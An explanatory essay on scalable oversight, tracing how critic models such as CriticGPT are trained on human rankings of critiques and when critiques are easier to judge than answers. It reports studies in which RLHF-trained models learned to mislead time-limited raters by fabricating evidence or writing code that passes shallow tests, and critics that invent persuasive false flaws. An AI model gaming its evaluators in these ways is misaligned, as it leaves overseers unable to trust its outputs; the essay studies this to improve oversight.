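# Who oversees the critic: training critique models on human judgements of critiques

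## Why a model that criticises answers needs a judge of its own

In AI safety research, a critic is a language model that points out flaws in another model's output, so that a person checking the output misses fewer of them. Researchers have built critics mainly for computer code and summaries, where even a careful reader can overlook a mistake. The person still has to decide whether to believe the critic. The most direct way to train a critic is to have it learn from such decisions.

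*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, was asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory named /safedir. GPT-4 produced a tidy program that checks whether the file's full path starts with the name of the permitted directory. A second model, CriticGPT, commented that this check is insecure because a user could get round it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) or a directory with a similar name.

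The comment correctly identifies a flaw. The path /safedir_old/passwords.txt lies outside the permitted directory, but the program would open it because the path starts with the eight characters "/safedir". The program would also accept a symbolic link inside /safedir that leads somewhere else, since it never checks where links lead. The function that CriticGPT recommended in the same comment would fix only the first problem, because it compares paths directory by directory without checking where links lead.

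Further down, CriticGPT criticised the program for opening files only for reading, and warned of possible vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated the severity of the other issues in this program. In another of their samples, a pair of functions that encrypt and decrypt a text, at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes a bug that does not exist, but they do not identify which. To find out, a reader has to know how a particular Python encryption library names its modules and what can go wrong when a programmer discards an authentication tag.

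### Learning from approval

An *answer* is the output under evaluation, such as a program, a summary or a proof. A *critique* is a text that claims one or more specific flaws in an answer, and the *critic* is the model that writes it. The *judge* is whoever evaluates the answer or the critique, normally a person.

Developers of chat models rely on people's judgements through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model first produces several answers to the same question, and people mark which they prefer. Human time is too expensive to spend on every answer that training requires, so the developers train another network, the *reward model*, to predict the marks. Then they adjust the original model until its answers score well with the reward model. In the usual formulation, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence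 with Large Language Models*, set out, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before RLHF began. KL measures how far π has drifted from π₀, and β sets the price of drifting. Correctness does not appear in the formula. It can enter only through r, and r comes from what people marked.

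This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder to spot for the people who compare its answers. If these raters regularly overlook some kind of error, the reward model learns to score answers with that error as if they were sound, and training does nothing to remove it. If the flawed answers also read more smoothly than the sound ones, training will favour them.

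Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the score that training maximises. They used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training on 250 questions for each task, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

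Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, and approval of the reading answers rose by 9.4 points when the reward model was trained on a public collection of user preferences, but correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before and 70.2% after. The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The reading model had learned to fabricate supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

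I would not lean on the size of these numbers, were it not that the direction is so unsurprising.

The models had seven billion parameters, very small by present standards, and the raters worked under tight time limits. For the programming task, the researchers also rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests instead of using a reward model, because a pilot study had shown that raters check programs about that superficially. The effect might be much smaller with a larger model and unhurried raters, but the formula gives no reason to expect it to vanish as long as raters systematically overlook errors.

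### The critic's own supervision

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise models on tasks they cannot reliably evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Amodei and colleagues (2016), who defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022), who defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A critic could help in both cases, by saving a competent rater's time or by pointing a less competent one to something they would not have thought to check.

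Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, have a notation that makes the division of labour clear. Write Q for a question, A for an answer and C for a critique:

- An unaided judge receives Q and A, and decides whether the answer contains flaws.
- A critic receives Q and A, and writes C.
- A judge of the critique receives Q, A and C, and decides whether C is valid and helpful.

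Someone judging an answer without a critique has to look for flaws that could be anywhere and of any kind, whereas someone judging a critique has a definite claim to check. With the file-opening program, a programmer might read the twelfth line several times without thinking of a neighbouring directory, but once someone mentions the possibility, they can settle the question by testing one path.

The argument so far assumes a good critic. Suppose developers train one by RLHF. People compare critiques, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the critic until its critiques score well. The formula is the same as before, except that y now stands for a critique, and it has the same weakness. The reward reflects validity, meaning that the claimed flaw is really in the answer, only through the judges' marks. If judges cannot recognise a *false flaw*, a problem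 that the critique asserts and the answer does not have, they may reward it. They may also mark down a valid critique because they cannot confirm it. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors who rated critiques for them might struggle to validate obscure claims or fail to see which important issues a critique had left out.

Someone therefore has to judge the critic, and that person may be the same rater whose oversights made a critic desirable. The critic can still help that rater under what Saunders and colleagues call a key assumption, that "evaluating the assistance task is simpler than evaluating the 'base' task." The base task is to produce the answer, and the assistance task is to criticise it. For example, they say that verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

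People who can't reliably judge programs may still be able to reliably judge comments on programs. If so, their judgements can train a useful critic, which in turn helps them judge programs better. If not, training pushes the critic towards whatever persuades them, and persuasive claims about false flaws can do harm. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that a critic had invented.

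The assumption is plausible for the file-opening program but less obviously so for the encryption functions, because a rater may lack the specialised knowledge needed to check the comments. Saunders and colleagues also did not think it held everywhere. They give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Help with that question may raise complex economic questions, and help with those may require predictions about the effects of climate change, so the judge never reaches a simpler question.

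### From proposals to trained critics

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) raised the problem of judging critiques before any of these critics existed. The paper considers a system that both answers questions and points out flaws in answers. A flaw it points out may be too hard for a person to judge, and may have flaws of its own that someone must point out. The paper therefore proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, so that the argument can continue down to a statement simple enough for a person to judge. Its only experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier in place of the human judge.

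In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling* in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Developers train assistants on human feedback, use them to help people evaluate harder tasks, and repeat. This proposal too relies on an assumption about difficulty, namely that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. This differs from the comparison that Saunders and colleagues make, since a person may well find a program easier to review than to write and still find a comment on it as hard to assess as the program itself.

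In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI thought that language models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work. They asked people to write critiques of summaries and trained models to imitate them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presented the result as a proof of concept, since people can evaluate a summary well enough in about ten minutes. People also rated the models' critiques, and the researchers used these ratings to help sort the critiques that other people saw, but not as a reward for the critic. They recognised that a critic trained by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no human labeller would have written.

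In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT using RLHF, with contractors ranking critiques by overall quality, so people's role shifted from writing good critiques to recognising them. This is more ambitious than training a critic to imitate human critiques, because the critic can in principle learn to find flaws that its judges would have missed, but it also depends much more on the judges. OpenAI announced at the time that it was beginning to integrate such critics into its process for collecting RLHF ratings. More than two years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production, so it is unclear what came of the plan.

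Some researchers have since taken people out of the critic's training. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a critic of code when its feedback leads another model to a successful correction. But many tasks have no similar way to check a correction, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says current training still often depends on feedback from humans or other AI systems.

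The question matters for the models of 2026 because their outputs have grown longer and more complex, while oversight still ends with human judgement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Unassisted raters, voting in groups of three, were right on 62.5% of the items. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the figure does not measure how accurate raters are in general, but these are the tasks on which a rater would want help.

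Current practice already relies on this assumption. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on critiques that language models wrote about the work of AI agents, annotators reviewed only records in which a model had flagged at least one error. The stated reason is that reviewing the unflagged records would have required annotators to carry out the original, more cumbersome evaluation themselves. This saved work, but annotators never saw the records in which every model had overlooked the errors.

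## How human comparisons of critiques train a critic

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with the usual RLHF procedure, using rankings of critiques instead of answers. At inference, a search procedure could also lengthen the critiques. What the critic learns from its judges depends on seemingly minor details, such as which of the contractors' ratings the reward model is trained to predict.

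### Rating four critiques

Training starts from a programming question and an answer to it. OpenAI says it trained CriticGPT on a large number of answers that contained mistakes, many of which contractors had planted. The researchers sampled several critiques of each answer. Each critique is a series of comments, and each comment is attached to a passage quoted from the answer, called a highlight.

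A contractor then looked at four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing where they came from, and filled in a form for each. Each question was scored from 1 to 7, and on all but the last, a 4 meant the contractor was unsure.

| Question | A mark of 1 | A mark of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critique name the known flaw? | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | problems missing | all problems mentioned |
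| Does it contain at least one nitpick, a true but unimportant complaint? | no | yes |
| Does it contain at least one false flaw? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | the worst | the best |

The first question makes sense only when someone has already described a flaw, as happens when the flaw was planted. Contractors also wrote down their reasons, and more experienced colleagues reviewed a random sample of their tasks (14% for the median contractor).

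The paper gives the size of the training data only in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but dividing the totals by the averages gives approximate counts. There were about 5,700 unmodified answers, each with four model-written critiques, and about 7,300 answers with planted flaws, each with three model-written critiques and one written by a person. According to OpenAI, the person who planted a flaw also wrote an example critique of it and then compared the critiques of that answer. If the example was one of the four, as seems likely from these counts, its author would presumably have recognised it, so the comparison was blind only for the other three.

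### From a ranking to a reward

McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model to predict only the overall ranking, which is the last question on the form, and used the more specific questions to evaluate critics. Building the reward from the specific marks, say by adding points for finding the known flaw and subtracting some for reporting a false one, would have required them to decide how many false flaws cancel out one real one. With an overall ranking, each contractor makes that decision for every set of critiques, and the reward model learns some average of their decisions.

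Suppose that a contractor ranks four critiques of the file-opening program from the previous section:

- Critique A points out that the program would accept a neighbouring directory with a similar name.
- Critique B points out the same flaw and also complains that the program opens files only for reading.
- Critique C makes only the complaint about reading.
- Critique D claims that the program deletes the file after opening it, which is false.

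A sensible contractor might rank them A, B, C, D. Four critiques can be paired in 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 ways, so this one ranking gives six comparisons: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. If the contractor gives two critiques the same overall mark, that pair has no winner. One ranking for each of the roughly 13,000 answers would give up to 78,000 comparisons, which is why it is useful to show contractors four critiques at once instead of two.

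The six comparisons are not independent, however. If the contractor believes critique D because it is confidently worded and puts it first, the ranking becomes D, A, B, C, and three of the six comparisons are wrong. One misjudged critique can therefore produce more wrong comparisons in a set of four than in a pair.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward model as a probabilistic predictor of preferences. The standard formula for the prediction is

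P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two critiques. The predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if r_A is one point higher, and 95% if it is three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the contractors' recorded preferences. If a contractor preferred A but the model scored it lower than B, training raises r_A and lowers r_B.

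Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding ten points to the score of every critique of an answer would not change the predictions, so a high score means only that a critique is better than others of the same answer, and they may all be bad. Similarly, a contractor filling in the form can give a 7 to one of four worthless critiques. Although the formula does not guarantee it, the scores turned out to carry some information across answers. McAleese and colleagues found that when they prioritized tasks whose critique had scored highly, they were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer false flaws.

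The last step of training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It repeatedly samples critiques from the current critic, makes those that score better than expected more probable and the others less so, and limits the size of each update so that one batch cannot change the critic too much. The reward model scores these critiques without contractors reading them, and it has to extrapolate from rankings of critiques that an earlier critic wrote.

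### Searching for longer critiques

McAleese and colleagues report that the critic trained with reinforcement learning (PPO) alone made fewer spurious claims but could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and contractors had caught earlier. They suspect that this is partly because the critic had become more conservative and partly because it had less compute behind it than ChatGPT. A longer critique is more likely to identify a real bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a false flaw. The researchers wanted to adjust this trade-off without training a new critic each time.

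Their method is called Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

1. The program appends to the critique the symbols that open a quotation. The critic now has to quote some part of the answer and comment on it, whether or not it would otherwise have stopped. The program samples four such continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from each of these two, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight, and opens another quotation. It then samples four continuations of each, which makes eight new candidates, and again keeps two.
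4. The search stops after four rounds. The first round has produced four candidates and each of the other three has produced eight, so there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 in all.
5. From all 28, including the short ones from early rounds, the program picks the critique with the highest value of reward + length modifier × number of highlights.

The removal in the third step matters because CriticGPT tends to finish with a general remark. Its critique of the file-opening program, for instance, ends with a call for the programmer to address the issues. Once that paragraph is removed, CriticGPT can continue with another specific comment.

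The length modifier is a bonus added to the reward for each highlight. Suppose critique X has a reward of 1.2 and two highlights, and critique Y has a reward of 0.8 and four highlights. With a modifier of 0.1, X scores 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 and Y scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the search returns X. With a modifier of 0.3, X scores 1.8 and Y scores 2.0, so the search returns Y. The scores are equal at a modifier of 0.2, where Y's two extra highlights add 0.4 points and make up for its lower reward.

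A lead of 0.4 points means, by the pairwise formula, that raters would prefer X to Y about 60% of the time. The search at a modifier of 0.3 therefore returns a critique that, according to the reward model, most raters would like less. I think this is defensible, since a rater looking for bugs may get more help from a long list than from the critique they would rank first. But it means the final critic reflects the researchers' choice of modifier as well as the contractors' preferences. McAleese and colleagues write that they do not know which balance would be best for collecting ratings.

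They tried four modifiers, which gave the trained critic an average of two, three, four or five highlights per critique. They also ran the same search, with the same reward model, on critiques from ChatGPT. This made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never as precise as the trained critic's, so the search does not replace the reinforcement learning. This is probably because the search can only choose among the comments a model offers. If none of the four continuations contains a valid criticism, the search still keeps two of them.

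### What the preference results measure

On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 62.8% of comparisons (60.5 to 65.1) and to ChatGPT's in 62.7% (59.6 to 65.8). These are 69% intervals, roughly one standard error either side, rather than the usual 95%. If the errors are roughly normal, the 95% intervals would be about 58% to 67% and 57% to 69%. Both exclude 50%, so there is little doubt that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques.

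OpenAI says CriticGPT beat ChatGPT partly because it produced fewer nitpicks and false flaws. But human critiques contained fewer of both than CriticGPT's, so this can't explain why CriticGPT also beat people. Contractors apparently valued the additional problems CriticGPT found enough to accept more nitpicks and false flaws. They had also had to decide how to make this trade-off when they ranked critiques overall during training.

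A critique can win a comparison even when both critiques in the pair invent a problem, so the 62.8% win rate is not the share of critiques that were valid. The rate also depends on the quality of the competing critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute contractors' weaker performance at finding bugs mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the tasks. An expert with plenty of time would presumably have been harder to beat.

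A more awkward problem is that the test asks contractors much the same question that was used to train the reward model. The critic's preference rate would also have risen if training had taught it to sound convincing about flaws that contractors cannot check. The result shows that the optimisation worked, in that people prefer what the reward model was trained to pick out. Checking whether the critiques are right requires a record of the flaws that does not come from the rater's impression of the critique.

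The estimate of how much computing power the training is worth has a firmer basis, because it uses planted flaws. McAleese and colleagues trained critics with between about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute and the full amount. (Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and it uses the most computing power.) At every scale, the trained critic missed fewer planted flaws than ChatGPT, and contractors preferred it on code containing those flaws. Larger versions of ChatGPT also missed fewer flaws than smaller ones. By extending that trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the trained critic.

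The researchers call the extrapolation naive, and it reaches well beyond the largest model they tested. I would also hesitate to apply the factor of 30 to ordinary bugs, because the critic was trained on planted flaws. The researchers noticed that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those flaws.

A separate comparison makes it less likely that CriticGPT's advantage came from an incidental difference in training. The production version of ChatGPT was trained with far more data and compute than the research critics, so McAleese and colleagues trained another version on a subset of ChatGPT's data, with a setup and training duration similar to CriticGPT's. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search was more precise and more comprehensive than this version. Training on rankings of critiques was therefore more useful for writing critiques of code than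 similar training on ordinary ChatGPT data.

### Imitation in 2022

Saunders and colleagues had used human judgements of critiques two years earlier, but for a different purpose. For their summarisation task they collected 15,277 training examples in which a person had written a critique, and trained the model to reproduce the text. They also collected 41,724 judgements on whether a critique was helpful, and trained the same model to predict the yes or no. Its helpfulness score for a critique is

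Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

where the two probabilities are those the model assigns to each answer. The researchers could then sample several critiques and use the one with the highest score.

Unlike CriticGPT's reward, this score means the same thing for every answer. A score of 0.9 is a prediction that a labeller would call the critique helpful, and if every critique of an answer scores 0.1, none is worth showing. This was useful to Saunders and colleagues because their model, like CriticGPT under forced quotation, had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. Unlike a ranking, though, a yes-or-no judgement cannot distinguish between two helpful critiques. They asked labellers to rank the helpful critiques but never used the rankings.

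Saunders and colleagues did not use any of these judgements to reward the critic, which continued to learn by imitating people. They listed the lack of reinforcement learning among their work's limitations.

### Human judgement in later critics

Published work since the start of 2025 does not seem to have repeated the full method of human rankings, a reward model and PPO. One reason is the cost of human annotation. Xie and colleagues write that critics such as CriticGPT rely heavily on human-annotated critique data, "which limits scalability", and *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) adds that the quality of the annotations is uncertain. Both papers reward the critic for the corrections its critiques lead to.

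OpenAI itself moved on. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a team at the company describes a newer code reviewer that can read a whole repository and run the code. They say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment, which goes some way towards explaining what happened to the plans of 2024. They judge a comment by its expected benefit:

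P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

CriticGPT's length modifier gives every highlight the same bonus, however long it takes to check. For the code reviewer described by Trębacz and colleagues, a comment has to be useful enough to justify the time spent reading it, and a correct remark about a typo may not be worth making. People evaluated the reviewer's comments on recent changes to open-source projects, and programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues present these results as evidence about the finished reviewer and do not describe training it on rankings.

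Other developers have gone back to imitation. More than 7,000 annotators wrote feedback on answers or edited them for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and a model learned to write similar feedback. The dataset's preference pairs compare edits of the answers, not the feedback. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a model that criticises two answers and then chooses between them. People wrote critiques for a small part of its training data, and the rest records only which answer was preferable.

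*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) takes existing human judgements of critiques from authors' public replies to their reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The researchers used a language model to label each criticism by whether the paper's authors accepted it and whether they promised to act on it. They then paired reviews so that one contained at least two more accepted criticisms than the other, and made further pairs by spoiling good criticisms. They trained a small model to favour the better review in each pair, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

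This is probably the closest recent work to CriticGPT's comparisons, although nobody compared the critiques directly. A second model predicted which of the model's criticisms authors would accept and act on, and that share rose from 8.0% to 14.7%, compared with 45.8% for GPT-5.2, a much larger model. Authors know their own papers better than a contractor knows someone else's code, but they are hardly neutral. They may dispute a valid objection, or concede a bad one because the reviewer helps decide whether the paper is accepted.

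Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, object that such replies are noisy labels, and use models to do the grading instead. The reward for their critic of scientific papers combines precision (the share of its points that are sound and substantive) with recall (the share of known good points that it covers). McAleese and colleagues avoided this kind of explicit formula by asking for an overall ranking. People only check the automated labels behind the reward. Three experts marked 226 points, and their judgements of whether a point was good correlated only moderately with the model's (0.624 on average), about as well as with one another's (0.597).

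Human judgements of critiques still entered the reward directly in Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The researchers first rewarded a critic of mathematical proofs for predicting the mark that an expert had given the proof: 0, 0.5 or 1. They saw that a critic could earn full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right mark and inventing the reasons. So experts also marked the critic's analyses on the same scale, and another model learned to predict those marks. The reward became a product:

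R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The first factor checks the layout, the second rewards an accurate mark for the proof, and the third is the predicted quality of the analysis. Because the factors multiply, an analysis with a quality mark of 0 gets no reward even if the critic has marked the proof correctly. In CriticGPT's training, by contrast, a false flaw is penalised only as much as contractors happen to mark the critique down for it. The average quality of the proof analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in marking proofs, although the grader was the same model that had supplied the reward. Shao and colleagues later automated the labelling of new proofs as well, and used no human annotation in the last two rounds of training.

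## What it means to say a critique is easier to judge than an answer

Saunders and colleagues remark that verifying a bug is easier than finding one, which is hard to deny. But "easier" can mean at least four things, and judging a critique can mean doing any of three different jobs. The remark applies to only some of the combinations.

### Four senses of "easier"

A developer who calls critiques easier to judge than answers might mean that

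- people need less time to judge them;
- different people agree more often about them;
- people's judgements of them are more often correct;
- people's judgements of them stay correct after a model has learned what wins approval.

Labels cost less when judges need less time, and a reward model can predict them more easily when judges agree more often, but the labels can still be wrong.

One of CriticGPT's comments on the encryption functions warned that the program imports its library under a name that an older, insecure library also uses. A rater who knows neither library can read this in ten seconds, find it plausible and approve it, which is far quicker than reviewing the functions but not much more accurate than guessing. A more careful rater might search the documentation for an hour and judge the comment correctly. That would save no time, because McAleese and colleagues report that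 their contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review an answer and write a critique.

People can also agree on a judgement that is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a function that makes n separate empty lists, and the program returns `[[]] * n`. In Python this expression repeats one list n times, so if the user later adds a number to one of the lists, the number appears in all of them. McAleese and colleagues use this flaw to illustrate how contractors plant bugs. Ten beginners who read a critique pointing it out might print the result, see n empty lists, as they would with a correct program, and all wrongly reject the critique. On the summaries that Saunders and colleagues studied, people agreed no more often when comparing critiques than when comparing answers (around 75% for both). This is evidence against the assumption that critiques are easier to judge, if "easier" means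 that people agree more, but it doesn't show which judgements were more accurate.

The last sense concerns whether raters' judgements stay accurate when a critic is trained on them. Suppose raters approve critiques that describe a specific consequence of the flaw and reject vague ones. As long as the critic's mistakes tend to be vague, the raters might be right nine times out of ten. But a critic rewarded by these raters will learn to attach a specific consequence to every complaint, real or not. The raters will then work as fast and agree as often as before, but they will be wrong much more often. A rater who approves a critique only if it includes an input that makes the program fail, and who runs the program to check, is hard to fool. However, this rater is slow and rejects every valid critique of a flaw that does not show up in a test.

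### Checking a claim, ranking critiques and ruling out omissions

Contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques checked individual claims, ranked whole critiques against each other, and decided whether a critique had missed anything serious. Of these tasks, only checking a claim can clearly be done by looking at a small part of the answer.

In the example with the lists, a rater needs only one line of the program and a two-line test to check the comment about the repeated list. But the program in McAleese and colleagues' illustration has another function, `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. In Python that drops the last element and leaves the rest in their original order (reversing the list would take `[::-1]`). This may be a slip in the illustration. Still, a rater can be certain that the comment about the repeated list is valid without looking at `reverse_list`. To decide whether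 the comment covers everything serious, they have to read that function too, which means judging the answer itself.

A judge can sometimes rank two critiques by checking only the claims they make, as when one is valid and the other false. Ranking is also less demanding than ruling out omissions, because a flaw that neither critique mentions cannot change their order. But this limits what a model can learn from rankings. If every critique sampled for this program overlooks `reverse_list`, no ranking of them will penalise the oversight.

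When both critiques are valid, however, the rater must decide which flaw matters more, and that can depend on the rest of the program. The repeated list does no harm if later code only replaces whole entries, but it corrupts the data if later code adds to them. McAleese and colleagues also told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. A contractor who prefers a short critique to a long one therefore needs some idea of whether the extra points in the long one were worth making.

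Checking even a single claim can require a lot of reading. In one sample from Saunders and colleagues, a critique of a summary about coronavirus measures in Los Angeles objects that the article never says a Navy ship was moving people away from hotspots. A labeller marked the critique as helpful, but to be sure the article never said this, they would have had to look through all of it. A critique that quoted a sentence contradicting the summary would have been quicker to check.

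A claim can be easy to check but hardly matter. One summary is about why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a more limited view of human rights. All five critiques listed for it concern the spelling of "principals", and labellers marked three of them as helpful. Anyone with a dictionary can confirm that the word should be "principles", but this doesn't show whether the summary represents Pompeo's reasons correctly.

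### The argument in numbered steps

The case for training critics on approval can be set out as follows:

1. Every serious flaw in an answer has a critique that a person can check.
2. The critic can find that critique.
3. People who check critiques accept valid ones and reject false ones.
4. People can tell which of several critiques is more useful, which includes noticing what each leaves out.
5. People can still do all this after the critic has trained on their approval.
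6. Approval of critiques is therefore a sound training signal.

In some tasks, every serious flaw has a checkable critique by definition. Saunders and colleagues trained models to add six-digit numbers and to criticise the results. Given 505579 + 900050 and the answer 1505629, the right critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. To check this, a person adds 5 and 9 in that column and confirms that the column to the right, 0 + 0, cannot produce a carry. Every wrong sum has at least one wrong digit, so it has a critique of this kind.

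Another of their tasks is 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The question is a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", and the answer must set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. In one example, the answer sets g to true and both f and a to false, and the critique names the clause "not g, or f, or a". A person can look up the three values and see that none of the conditions holds. Without the critique, they would have to check clauses until they found one that failed. But simple programs stood in for the human judges, and the researchers chose these tasks because their critiques are easier to evaluate than their answers, so success on them cannot show how common such tasks are.

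Critiques of ordinary work are harder to judge. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to localise or explain, a case they did not investigate. Suppose one function returns an empty value when a file is missing, and another, several hundred lines away, treats an empty value as an empty file and saves it over the backup. Neither line is wrong by itself. A critique can describe the flaw, but to check it a person has to read both functions and trace how the program gets from one to the other. An obscure claim about a library may concern only a short line of code, but the rater may lack the knowledge to judge it.

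With the climate question from Saunders and colleagues, checking never ends. If an answer recommends a carbon tax, a critique might object that the tax would cost more than it saves. A person can judge that objection only with an estimate of the damage from further warming, which is as hard to check as the answer. A model may also detect some flaws that it cannot put into words, leaving no critique to check.

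People's ability to check a critique helps only if the critique points out the flaw. McAleese and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked contractors to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to hard competition problems, within twenty minutes and without running the code. Showing the contractors a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power, because they had sampled many attempts to obtain the solutions but only one critique of each.

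Accepting valid critiques and rejecting false ones are separate skills, and the remark about verifying bugs is only about accepting valid ones. A rater needs both, because they don't know in advance whether the bug is real. If a critique correctly claims that a function crashes on some input, one such input confirms it. To reject a false claim of this kind, the rater has to satisfy themselves that no input crashes the function, which may be as hard as judging the whole function. Critiques in 3-SAT avoid this problem because they name the clause, so the rater can confirm or refute them by checking the three values in that clause. A developer can make code critiques more like this by asking the critic to supply the failing input.

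Saunders and colleagues warn that misleading critiques of good answers may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor answers. They also note that people's preferences on subjective tasks may differ so much that any answer is open to criticism. In that case, there may be no correct judgement of whether a critique is valid.

People can tell which critique is more useful only if they can judge how important its points are and notice what it leaves out, and they may need to know the whole answer to do that. Planting a flaw helps because raters can check whether each critique mentions it.

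Even if raters judge an untrained critic's critiques accurately, their judgements may become less reliable once the critic is trained on them. Training favours whatever raters approve of, including what they approve of by mistake. The result depends largely on the easiest way for the critic to get approval. When an answer is full of obvious bugs, it can simply point one out. But when an answer is sound, there is nothing valid to point out, so a critic that has to write something can do well only with nitpicks or made-up faults that sound convincing.

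The conclusion does not require every premise to hold always. A reward can favour valid critiques on average even if raters often make mistakes. But whether the resulting critic helps people judge answers depends on how often each step fails, and rough numbers are enough to show how much.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose half of a set of answers are flawed, and a judge working unaided assesses 75% of the answers correctly. The judge then gets a critic, and rejects an answer if and only if they accept a critique of it. The critic finds a real flaw in 80% of the flawed answers, and the judge accepts 90% of these valid critiques. The critic also claims to find a flaw in half of the good answers. The table shows the results for 100 answers if the judge accepts 20% or 60% of these false critiques.

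| | Judge accepts 20% of false flaws | Judge accepts 60% of false flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected | 36 | 36 |
| Flawed answers approved | 14 | 14 |
| Good answers approved | 45 | 35 |
| Good answers rejected | 5 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 81% | 71% |

The judge's accuracy is 75% without the critic. The critic raises it to 81% in the first case and lowers it to 71% in the second. The critic finds as many real flaws in both cases, and the judge recognises them equally well. Accuracy is lower in the second case only because the false flaws are more persuasive. If the judge accepted 44% of false flaws, the critic would make no difference to accuracy.

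With q for the share of flawed answers, the general formula is

accuracy = q × found × accepted + (1 − q) × (1 − raised × believed)

where "found" and "accepted" are the rates for valid critiques, and "raised" and "believed" are the rates for false flaws on good answers.

The formula also shows why being better at judging critiques than answers is not enough. Suppose the judge again believes only 20% of false flaws, but the critic finds a real flaw in only 40% of flawed answers. The judge then accepts 18 of 20 valid critiques and rejects 20 of 25 false ones. They are right about 38 of 45 critiques, or 84%, which is better than their 75% on answers. Yet their verdicts on the answers are right only 63% of the time, because they approve all 30 flawed answers in which the critic found nothing.

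The share of flawed answers also matters. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed and the other rates are the same as in the first column, the judge rejects 72 flawed answers and 90 good ones, so most rejections are mistakes. Its accuracy is 88.2%, slightly worse than the 90% from approving everything.

A sensible judge would not follow the rule so rigidly. They would read the answer themselves and might reject it for a reason the critic had missed. The numbers therefore show what can happen when people rely on the critic both when it finds a fault and when it doesn't, but they don't measure how often this happens.

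### The analogy with complexity theory

Saunders and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect critiques to help, based on an analogy from Irving and colleagues' paper on debate. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving or checking them grows with their size. The analogy treats a person as a computer that can do only a feasible amount of work and a model as a computer without limits. The question is then which problems the two can solve together.

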